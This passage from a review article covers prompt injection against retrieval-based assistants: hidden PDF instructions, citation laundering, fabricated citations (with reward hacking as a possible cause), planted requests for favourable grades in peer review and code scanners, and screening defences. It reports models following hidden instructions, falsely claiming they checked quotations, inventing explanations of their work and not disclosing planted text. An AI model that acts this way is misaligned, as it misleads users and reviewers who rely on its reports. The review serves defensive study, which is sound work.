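Separating the channels did not protect every model. In one of the retrieval tests, GLM-4.7 still disclosed the secret 91.5% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Flash 75.5% and Qwen3.5-397B 20.5%. The separated layout is still text in the same token sequence, so it works only if the model follows it, and Zhu does not present it as a complete defence. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the layout might find a way around it.

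Replacing the secret with a placeholder after retrieval, before the document reached the model, was the only measure that stopped every disclosure in both models tested. That works for passwords, but the letting company can't remove the notice period from a lease when the tenant has asked what it is.

Individual rates can also vary considerably between runs. With one kind of planted claim, Gemini never disclosed the secret in a test using a standard retrieval toolkit, but disclosed it in 29.0% of trials when Zhu repeated the test. Zhu does not explain the difference.

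### A correct answer that nobody asked for

An assistant can correctly carry out a planted task that nobody authorised. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five numbered questions and an optional challenge. Two versions of the PDF looked the same on screen and on paper, but the second had extra text that software could extract and a reader could not see. The hidden text included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

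Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Neither added a problem to the normal quiz, but both solved the sixth problem correctly when given the altered one.

Neither assistant complied with other hidden text that asked for a cryptographic signature and the name of the model. Claude noted that the extra problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem. Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

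What the assistants did is partly defensible, because the request was for a *complete* answer sheet and a teacher who read their notes could delete the extra answer in seconds. But whoever wrote the hidden text had added to the teacher's answer sheet without permission.

A ranking of instructions may not prevent this. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI train models to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and a sixth problem doesn't contradict a request to solve the quiz. Kariyappa and Suh define conflict more broadly, to include going beyond what the user or operator authorised. By their definition, the assistants should have left the problem alone.

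Cited answers have the same weakness. If the guide to moving out contained an instruction to add a sentence recommending a removal firm, that sentence could be true and its citation accurate. It would then pass a check of facts and citations. A reviewer could tell that the tenant hadn't asked for a recommendation only by comparing the answer with her question.

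## Fabricated and misdirected citations

The rate of bad citations under attack means little unless it is compared with the rate when there is no attack. The two best recent sources for that baseline measure rather different things.

### How often models invent references unprovoked

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference. The models had to give a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier such as a DOI, a publication's permanent code. They had no web search and no documents beyond the passage. The researchers looked for each title in four indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and called a reference fabricated if its title was in none of them.

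The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. These are shares of all responses, including refusals, which lowers the rate for Opus 4.8 because it declined 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. The five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models.

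The task was also unusually hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the original reference was a fabrication that had been published. The model therefore had no real original to recall and could only offer some other real paper. The range describes how models perform when asked for a complete reference from memory. It is weak evidence about a RAG system that cites only by source identifier, but it does apply when such a system names a work it never retrieved. If the letting company's assistant cites a housing statute to support its answer, and no statute was among the three documents, the name came from the model's memory.

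Models also made mistakes when they cited real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the others. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A program that checks only whether an identifier exists would accept that reference.

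In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked 10 models for references in four academic fields and, depending on the model, could not find 11.4% to 56.8% of them in three databases. A follow-up check suggested that about a tenth of the missing references did exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of missing references, 8 percentage points above the older Haiku 3.5, so newer models do not always do better. When Naser gave the models the same topics without requesting references, their 3,030 responses contained no formal citations.

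The request itself may therefore be a cause, and Naboulsi (2026) tested this directly in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means that a model learns to score well on the measure used in training while getting worse at what the measure was meant to represent. Post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, might lead to reward hacking with citations if graders prefer answers that look well sourced and don't look the sources up.

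Naboulsi tested 12 open-weight models (three families, each at four stages of training) on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Post-trained models fabricated at least one citation in 34% of answers when the prompt didn't mention sources, and in 74% when Naboulsi asked for at least two citations. The rate was 45% when Naboulsi asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. Raw models rarely cited anything. Three of them fabricated less when asked for citations, but a fourth, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more.

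Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven". One result supports it: a simple program that scored only surface features of the citations rated the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so a careless grader would be rewarding quantity. But most of the rise in fabrication had already happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and is not yet rewarded for its own. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the real work was obscure, and it didn't. Ordinary obedience could explain the results just as well, since a model told to supply two citations will supply two. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. The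 automated judge tended to mistake real references for fake ones, so the absolute rates may be too high.

Builders can act on this without knowing the cause. Requiring a minimum number of citations encourages models to invent some. When Naboulsi instead told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

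### Why a citation can part from its answer

A model can cite works that do not exist, but in a RAG system the more common error is probably attaching a real identifier to the wrong claim. This can happen because the model can choose a fact based on one piece of information and choose which source to credit based on another.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that decide whether to cite. They asked it short factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same shape. Just after the answer, the model could either open a square bracket, which starts a citation, or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers copied small pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference each piece restored:

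score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the strength of the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. "Clean" is the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the run with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the corrupted run with a piece of activity copied in from the clean run. A score of 1 means that the copied piece fully restored the citation, and a score of 0 means that it had no effect.

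In one example, van Dort and Heuss ask a model for the capital of Uganda and supply a document that gives it as Kampala. An early layer of the model marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carries over to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but changing the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on whether the document and the question share a name.

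The process was also fragile, since disrupting one component could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, though no single component could produce a citation by itself. Strengthening all the components together restored over 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On harder questions with several documents, it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right set of documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so almost all answers still failed to do so.

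The researchers tested one small, old model and gave it a single document in the main experiments, so the results concern whether it cites rather than which document it picks. They also did not trace how the model produces the answer. Their interpretation that the two processes run separately is plausible, but they haven't shown it directly. If it is correct, that would be a problem for the letting company, since a shared name can't identify the right source when all three documents mention tenants.

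Guo measured which documents Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another small model, tends to cite. With three genuine documents and no attack, the model cited the first in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. When Guo swapped the labels between documents, the model cited the label [S1] twice as often as it cited the document that had originally carried that label, so the citation followed the label more than the content. A model with these biases will sometimes cite the handbook for a fact from the lease simply because the handbook came second.

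### The citation-laundering experiment

Guo's main experiment tested whether an attacker can exploit this gap to make a model give a chosen wrong answer and cite a chosen trusted document for it, as in the misdirected citation to the tenant's lease. Guo calls this citation laundering.

The questions came from two public datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA, and required combining facts from several sources. Each question came with three documents. Two were genuine, contained the evidence for the correct answer, and stayed in place throughout, while the attacker controlled the third. The trusted document was always the genuine one that a careful reader would open first, so a citation to it would look reasonable.

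Guo tested six open-weight models with several kinds of planted text. The two most relevant here are text that only stated falsehoods, without giving any instruction, and text that explicitly told the model what to answer and which source to credit. The table gives the results on MultiModalQA, where each figure is based on 100 questions. "Wrong" means the answer contained the attacker's chosen error, and "laundered" means it also cited the trusted document the attacker had chosen.

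| Model | Cited the trusted document, no attack | Wrong, no instruction | Laundered, no instruction | Wrong, explicit instruction | Laundered, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 88% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 52% | 47% |
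| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 39% | 32% |

Guo used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the reference model for preparing the planted text. The model gave the chosen wrong answer 1% of the time without an attack and 68% of the time with the instruction-free text. Replacing the third document with scrambled words left the rate at 1%, so the false claims caused the errors rather than the mere presence of an odd document. The same text, unchanged, also misled the other five models. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the six without an attack, answering 85% of the questions correctly, but it gave the chosen wrong answer most often under attack.

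For five of the six models, the explicit instruction produced *fewer* wrong answers than the plain falsehoods did.

Getting the model to cite a chosen document was much harder than getting it to state the false fact. Of the reference model's 68 wrong answers, only 13 cited the chosen document. This figure understates the danger of the attack, because Guo counted a success only when the model cited the one document selected in advance. When the model gave the wrong answer and cited a different document, that document was typically the genuine source it would have cited anyway. A reader who sees a false answer credited to a respectable document is misled whether or not the attacker chose that document.

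Guo argues that a model's exposure depends on how readily it cites, not on its size or accuracy. This is partly true almost by definition. Qwen2-VL-2B almost never wrote an identifier in the standard format, so it could rarely attach one to a falsehood, but it still gave the wrong answer in 48% of the instruction-free trials, and nobody could have audited its answers. Models that do cite give an attacker citations to redirect, which is a problem for builders because they want models that cite.

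Beyond that, the pattern is weaker than Guo suggests. Gemma-4-E4B was by far the most vulnerable, although three of the other models cited the trusted document more often without an attack. Gemma seems to have been vulnerable because it followed the planted instructions. Under the explicit instruction, it cited the chosen document in 92% of answers, and some of its outputs repeated the instruction word for word. Qwen3-8B cited far more than Gemma without an attack, but laundered only 9% of answers when the planted text contained no instruction. Six models are too few to separate the effect of a tendency to cite from that of a tendency to follow instructions.

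The system prompt also made a difference. When Guo used it to tell the reference model to attach a citation to every claim, the laundering rate under the explicit instruction rose from 13% to 29%. This fits Naboulsi's finding that demanding citations produces bad ones.

On HotpotQA, the explicit instruction produced laundering rates from 0% to 80%. These rates have to be compared with a baseline, because several models gave the attacker's wrong answer and cited the trusted document for it even without an attack, in up to 13% of cases. Under the explicit instruction, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 12% to 20% and Phi-4-mini's from 11% to 18%, so the attack accounted for less than half of each final rate. Gemma's rate rose from 7% to 80%, mostly because of the attack.

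### What caused the wrong answers

A wrong answer with a trusted citation doesn't prove that the hostile document was responsible, since the model might have made the mistake by itself. Guo checked by removing one document at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changed. The influence of document *i* is

Δᵢ = KL( P(answer | question, all documents) ‖ P(answer | question, all documents except *i*) )

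Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if removing the document leaves the probabilities of the model's answers unchanged, and it grows as they shift. Guo excluded the identifiers from the calculation so that it reflected only the answer's content.

Under the explicit instruction, the reference model laundered 13 of 100 answers. When Guo required proof of cause, the rate fell to 8%, because the hostile document had the greatest influence in only 8 of those answers. For the instruction-free text, the rate fell from 13% to 5%. In 7 of the 13 answers for that text, the trusted document that the model cited had the greatest influence, and Guo defines such a citation as honest.

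It would not look honest to the tenant. Her answer still says 30 days, and the lease it cites still says 60. For somebody judging the harm to readers, 13% is the right figure, while the lower ones answer a narrower question about mechanism. They may also be too low. The formula covers the whole answer, so a reply that borrows several phrases from the lease will depend heavily on the lease even if "30" came from the guide. When Guo measured only what made the wrong answer itself more likely, the hostile document came first in all 20 cases examined for each of five kinds of planted text. (The instruction-free text in the table was not one of the five.)

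Guo also tried a support check and a defence based on the same removal test. Both belong with the other methods for checking whether a source supports an answer.

Guo tested small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and no large commercial ones. The samples are also small. A rate of 13 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21%, so most of the differences of a few points in the table are not meaningful. The gap between Gemma and the reference model is far too large to be due to chance. Guo also gave the models their documents directly, so these results don't show whether a retriever would have found the hostile one. In a separate test with about 500 documents, a retriever did, placing the instruction-free text among the top five results for 97% of questions, but a real collection may hold millions of documents.

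How often citation laundering would succeed against a current frontier model is unknown.

### Planted text and works that do not exist

Guo mentions earlier work on attacks that cause made-up citations but doesn't name any of it. Published experiments on such attacks are scarce. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of systems that search many web pages and write long cited reports. It classifies fabricated references as a natural failure, meaning one that can happen without an attacker.

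They also use "citation laundering" differently from Guo, to mean a report that cites the poisoned page itself. In the terms used here, that is a faithful citation of a false source, and there is more evidence for it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a short text added to one frequently retrieved page can make deep-research agents cite it and promote whatever the attacker chooses, across many questions. Luo and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which about 13 words on a single page were cited in 38% to 51% of reports from three open-source systems.

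The closest test of citations to nonexistent works involved an assistant's memory rather than ordinary retrieval. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads outside material in the background while its owner is away. On a private copy of a social network for AI agents, they posted discussions of three papers that did not exist, with plausible authors, venues and DOIs. The posts contained no instructions. The researchers then gave the assistant a task to which the papers would have been relevant, and counted it as misled if it used one without a warning.

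All the assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with five different personalities. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, four of the personalities were misled in 42% to 50% of runs and the sceptical one in none. Giving the assistants web search, which they could choose not to use, lowered the rate for those four to between 17% and 42%. With search, the sceptical one was misled in 8% of runs, probably one run in twelve.

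The effect could outlast the conversation. When the user asked the assistant to review the session and save anything useful, it later cited an invented paper in a new session 73% of the time, or 47% with web search. By then its notes might not record that the paper came from a stranger's forum post. If nobody asked it to save anything, the rate was zero. In those tests, the researchers directed the assistant to the planted post. When the post was one of 20 in a feed, the rate never exceeded 7%, and it was zero with web search. The researchers used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw that its developers have since changed, and a model scored the results.

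Nothing comparable exists for source identifiers. These experiments do not establish whether a hostile instruction can get a model to cite [S7] when the system retrieved only three documents.

An invented paper in a planted document is more troublesome because the model copies the reference accurately from text it was given, so a program that compares the reference with the retrieved documents will find a match. Only a search of an outside index would show that the paper doesn't exist, and even that wouldn't show who invented it. As Luo and colleagues point out, a reader who can't open a cited page can't tell whether the model invented it, the owner deleted it or the site showed the model something different. Keeping a copy of every retrieved page at least makes it possible to check whether the model invented the cited one.

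## False assurances that text is exact or has been checked

A program checks a quotation against a lease by comparing the two texts character by character until it finds a difference or reaches the end of the quotation. A language model can write "this matches the lease word for word" without completing such a comparison, because it generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of the answer. The sentence may still be true, and the lease may well influence it, since the lease is in the model's input.

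### Reports of work that never happened

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 textbook problems and looked for responses that described calculations the model had never run. They confirmed ten such responses, eight from ClimateGPT (a family of models built for climate questions) and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from frontier models, but they searched only for suspicious wording, which could miss subtler cases.

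A milder version did turn up in GPT-5.5. One problem asked how emissions spread on an overcast night and specified which published coefficients to use. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its code contained a different set. Ran and colleagues noticed the mismatch because they had required the model to solve the problem in code, which they could read. To someone with only the written explanation, the answer would have appeared to follow the instructions.

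Readers can't identify these inventions by their tone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives a single anecdote in which Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files and explained what one of the scripts did with equal confidence. When the researcher challenged it, the model admitted making up the explanation.

A model can also skip a check it has been told how to do. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables with one value missing. The instructions said that a missing value was unknown and forbade guessing, and one tool call would have supplied it. In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B declared an answer established without getting the missing value. Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times.

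Bronder then replayed the 33 cases from the point where Qwen had answered. When the tool supplied the missing value, Qwen withdrew every answer the value contradicted and kept every answer it supported. When the tool replied without the value, Qwen changed none of its answers, so an extra turn did not help without new evidence.

In a separate experiment with 64 cases, ordinary code decided when evidence was needed. The code didn't know the right answers, but it tried each possible value for the missing information. If the correct answer depended on that value, the code rejected any answer given without it. It caught 21 such answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the code fetched the evidence, the model corrected all ten and kept the other eleven. These were artificial puzzles with a single gap, and few real documents mark what is missing so clearly, but the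 design is worth copying because the model no longer decides whether to check.

### Real checks of the wrong thing

Even a check that did take place can give false assurance. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research done with AI, separates the claim an author makes, what a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is right for what it ran. Suppose the letting company's assistant compares its 30-day quotation with the guide to moving out, where the same sentence appears. The assistant correctly reports an exact match, but the tenant will assume that the quotation was compared with the lease.

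A check may also cover less than its report suggests. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested AI research assistants on tool outputs that either disclosed their limits or omitted them. The assistants claimed too much far more often when the limits were missing, except in the group of tests about the origin of information. Other models, assigned to verify the assistants' answers, reversed their judgements in most cases once they saw the fuller output. A quotation checker that could read only the first ten pages of a scanned lease should therefore state this limit in its report.

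### The legal citation study

*Is this Citation on Point?*, by Apurv Verma, provides the clearest measurements of false checking without an attacker. American lawyers often cite the exact page of a court's opinion that supports their point. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, treated them as correct, and altered copies of them. In some copies he replaced the case with an unrelated one, and in others he changed only the page number.

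Each model received the lawyer's passage and the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation gave one. It had to decide whether the source supported the passage and give a reason. Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models. The table shows results for five of them on court opinions, first with the basic instructions and then with instructions to check that any quoted words appeared on the page. A false alarm is a valid citation that the model rejected.

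| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, told to check quotations | False alarms, told to check quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
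| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Almost any model could spot the wrong case, but all of them often missed the wrong page. They did better on legal briefs, catching 52% to 83% of wrong pages with the basic instructions. Some of the misses Verma counted may not have been errors, since a changed page can support the point by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with his labels 84–88% of the time.

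In roughly two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, it asserted that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. One passage quoted a few words from a Supreme Court opinion, and Verma had moved the citation from page 462 to page 457. GPT-5 accepted it, saying "The target content includes this exact language". No attacker had asked for this false assurance. GPT-5 may have remembered the opinion from its training or taken the words from the passage it was supposed to be checking, but it can't have found them on page 457. In another example, the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 supplied a quotation about considering an alleged misrepresentation in its context and credited it to that page.

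The study also examined the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted and in which the lawyer's passage quoted the source word for word. In 92% of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page. This figure isn't the share of errors that GPT-5 missed, and the paper doesn't give the number of cases behind it. A high figure is unsurprising because Verma had deliberately pointed the citations away from the right page, but it shows that a program that simply searched the cited page for the quoted words would have rejected 92% of these citations.

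Telling the models to do that search themselves helped only partly. GPT-5 still accepted 31% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and it rejected more valid citations than before. It caught 14.1 percentage points more of the errors in passages with quotations and 10.5 points more in those without. If it had begun looking up quotations reliably, nearly all the improvement should have been in the passages that contained them. Verma concludes that the instructions made models more suspicious of everything.

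Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on them. They still add things to documents they are given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### Planted requests for a good verdict

Nobody was trying to mislead GPT-5 in the legal study, but people do try to mislead models that grade essays, review research or scan software. They want a favourable verdict, which readers rely on instead of checking for themselves, much as they rely on a label saying that text is exact.

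*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, describes roughly 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and professional research papers out of ten, with and without planted text telling them to award full marks. The planted text raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark, across the three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

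Most of the increase in marks came from particular models. The marks Claude Opus 4.5 gave hardly changed, and those from GPT-5.2 changed too little to matter. Gemini 3 Pro added more than a mark to the longer papers in some versions of the test and nothing in others. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, added nearly two marks on average. The planted text was simple, and Wanjura and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks might have a larger effect.

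The models almost never told the user about the planted text, even when they didn't follow it. The frontier models mentioned it in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, in 0.1%. Some of the planted text included an instruction not to mention it, so the models may have been following that instruction in some of these cases. Developers can't assume that a document is free of hostile instructions because the model gave no warning.

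#### Papers sent for peer review

Authors have tried the same thing on reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 instances in papers posted on arXiv, a public archive of research. Most asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept the paper. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of this text, the model's review included the paper's weaknesses despite a request to leave them out. The review was positive, but so was the one the model wrote without the planted text, so the experiment couldn't show that asking for a positive review had worked.

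Conferences treat the attempt as misconduct whether or not it succeeds. The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to accept one, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), another large conference, ICLR, wrote a similar rule into its 2026 policy.

The best evidence that hidden text changes real reviews comes from ICML, which hid an instruction in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. The instruction told any model that read it to put two randomly chosen phrases in the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models. The Transmitter (2026) reports that the conference rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy. Hundreds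 of reviewers had therefore submitted text shaped by a hidden instruction, apparently without noticing. The instruction's success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored it. Adding two phrases to a review is also a much smaller change than altering its verdict.

Laboratory results on verdicts can be far worse than Wharton's. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models review papers from a collection of 1,136. The highest success rate they found for planted text against proprietary models was 80%. The two studies used different models, planted texts and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

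#### Notes to software scanners

Attackers also leave notes for AI scanners. Koi Security found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that posed as an add-on for a popular programming tool and stole passwords and access keys. The attacker had added a note, which had no effect when the program ran, falsely telling any AI scanner reading the code that it was legitimate and had already been tested. Koi doesn't know whether this fooled any scanner. A non-AI analysis had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package up, and The Hacker News (2025) reported nearly 19,000 downloads by December 2025.

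Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes similar notes in scripts that customers had uploaded to Cloudflare's servers. The researchers added such notes to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven models. The frontier models mostly resisted, but one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Large numbers of notes often made models more suspicious. With the most heavily altered scripts, some frontier models returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, and a system that allows scripts when it receives no verdict would have let them through.

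Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found even less effect. He gave eight models 100 pieces of code, each with one known security flaw, and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had approved it. Detection rates changed by −5% to +4%, and no change was statistically significant. His explanation is that a flaw is either in the code or not, whereas the quality of a research paper is a matter of opinion, which is easier to sway.

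That average hides some individual failures. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that the planted comments still led to 28 misses in Thornton's data, and that another tool dropped a genuine finding in one of three runs because a comment claimed the code was safe. Thornton also wrote his comments in advance. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), misleading descriptions of code changes got past one reviewing tool in 35% of cases and past another, where the attackers could revise their text, in 88%. Removing the descriptions largely restored detection.

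### "30 days", marked exact

No public experiment appears to have tested whether a hostile document can make a model label altered text exact. Related results suggest that it can. GPT-5 claimed exact matches that didn't exist without being asked to, and planted text has changed the verdicts of some models. Zhu's tests of forged metadata also support the possibility, though they measured leaked secrets. None of these results measures how often models falsely label text exact, so builders shouldn't use them to estimate that rate.

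It is also unclear which earlier experiment the lease most resembles. By Thornton's reasoning, a model should be hard to fool about whether a clause contains "60" or "30", because that is a plain fact. But whether a quotation appears on a page is just as plain, and GPT-5 often got that wrong without any pressure.

Suppose the guide to moving out quotes the lease's clause with "30 days" in place of "60 days", and includes a note that the wording has been checked against the signed lease. The assistant might then tell the tenant that her lease requires 30 days' notice, quote the altered clause, credit it to [S1] and mark it as exact. She would see the same answer whether the assistant had copied the assurance from the note, compared the quotation with the guide and found a genuine match, or marked it as exact without comparing anything.

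The altered clause differs from the real one by a single character. A program that compares the two will always detect the difference. A model that judges by subject, as GPT-5 seems to have done with the court opinions, has very little basis for telling them apart, because both are about a tenant giving written notice.

If the tenant asks the assistant whether it is sure, its reply is more generated text and doesn't show that the wording was checked. She would need a record from the program that did the comparison, showing which two texts it compared, which copy of the lease it used and what the result was. Even if only the letting company's code can add the exactness label, the model could still write "this is the exact wording" in its answer, and she may not know that the phrase doesn't show a check was done. Deleting such phrases automatically would catch the obvious ones but miss others,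 so the company should also display the real label outside the answer, where the model can't write, and tell tenants to rely only on that label.

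## Screening documents before the model reads them

The letting company would have fewer bad answers to catch if the planted text in the guide never reached the model or had no effect on it. A developer can clean the retrieved text, mark it as untrusted, drop suspicious passages or change the model itself, and can combine these methods.

| Method | What it can stop | What it costs | How failure shows |
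|---|---|---|---|
| Removing text that people can't see | Instructions hidden in a page's code or formatting | A little time, and some useful text such as image descriptions | It usually doesn't, because the model receives the text as normal |
| Marking documents as untrusted | Some open commands | Almost nothing | Only in the answer, if somebody notices |
| Dropping passages that a classifier flags | Instructions that resemble its training examples | Harmless documents | Missed attacks are silent, and false alarms leave a source missing |
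| Training or steering the model | Many open commands | Access to the model's weights, and some of its ability | The model refuses harmless text or loses details |

### Removing hidden text

Web pages contain text that browsers don't normally display, and extraction software often copies it into the document collection. Cleaning deletes this hidden text. A related step, Unicode normalisation, removes invisible characters and replaces many unusual ones with standard ones.

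*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested cleaning and normalisation on 6,200 pages that imitated social media. Without either step, models followed planted instructions in 24.9% of queries. Cleaning alone reduced this to 13.1%, and normalisation alone to 21.3%. Using both and requiring a citation in every sentence reduced it to 4.7%. Cleaning added about 3% to the response time, and the two steps together reduced the share of questions the models could answer by about two percentage points. Roughly half of the remaining failures came from visible instructions. The citation rule may also do harm, since a similar requirement more than doubled the rate of citation laundering in Guo's experiment.

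PDFs are harder to clean because the page a person sees can differ from the text that software extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested 25 kinds of mismatch on seven commercial AI services, and every service let through between 12 and 21 of them. Some involved no hidden text, so a filter for hidden text would not catch them. A lease could show "60 days" on the page while the model received "30 days".

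Reading an image of each page avoids most of this. Gemini's web chat seemed to work that way and let through none of the 25 in documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages it let through 21, and the user got no notice that anything had changed.

Screening the original file before extracting its text also helps. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) gave a standard classifier only the extracted text of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions, and it detected 25.2% of them. A detector that also examined the files' structure found 971, and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. However, these were artificial one-page documents, and the detector did worse than chance on one hiding method that the researchers had left out of its training.

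### Marking text as untrusted

Marking, also called spotlighting, puts delimiters around each document and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested it on 122 tasks with real documents, including company accounts, federal rules and medical abstracts. The planted instructions imitated each document's professional style. Marking reduced attack success from 25.4% to 18.9% without reducing the share of tasks the model completed. Repeating the task after the document worked equally well. Neither improvement was statistically significant once Pai allowed for the number of comparisons.

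Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* that a brief warning did not stop their stronger attack, while explicit rules in the system message cut its success rate to 1–3%. When the same rules were placed after the question, the rate was still 33% on one model. The effect of marking varies by model. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), marking lowered attack success from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama-3.1-70B but only from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b.

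Pai also tried having a model rewrite the documents first. Rewriting everything left attack success almost unchanged at 24.6% and reduced completed tasks from 91.8% to 82.8%. A version that concentrated on suspicious sentences lowered attack success to 15.6%, with 86.9% of tasks completed. But rewriting is a poor choice for a system that quotes its sources, because the model no longer sees the original wording.

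### Dropping suspicious passages

A passage classifier is a model, usually small, that scores each passage for signs of a hostile instruction. The system drops any passage that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also drops more harmless text.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers on the text that simulated assistants receive from their tools. The share of harmless outputs they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message saying that a password had been updated. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on one benchmark and 2.1% on another. Its developers had trained it on data from the first. A vendor's published score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on leases, so a builder should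 test it on the company's own documents.

Screening can also flag harmless documents that discuss attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that a version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier, flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless documents about security.

In RAG, a false alarm can lead to a wrong answer. If a classifier flags the tenant's lease and passes the guide, it removes the only document that says 60 days. The assistant will then probably answer "30 days" and accurately cite the guide. The system should at least record which documents it dropped.

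### The retrieval-gate study

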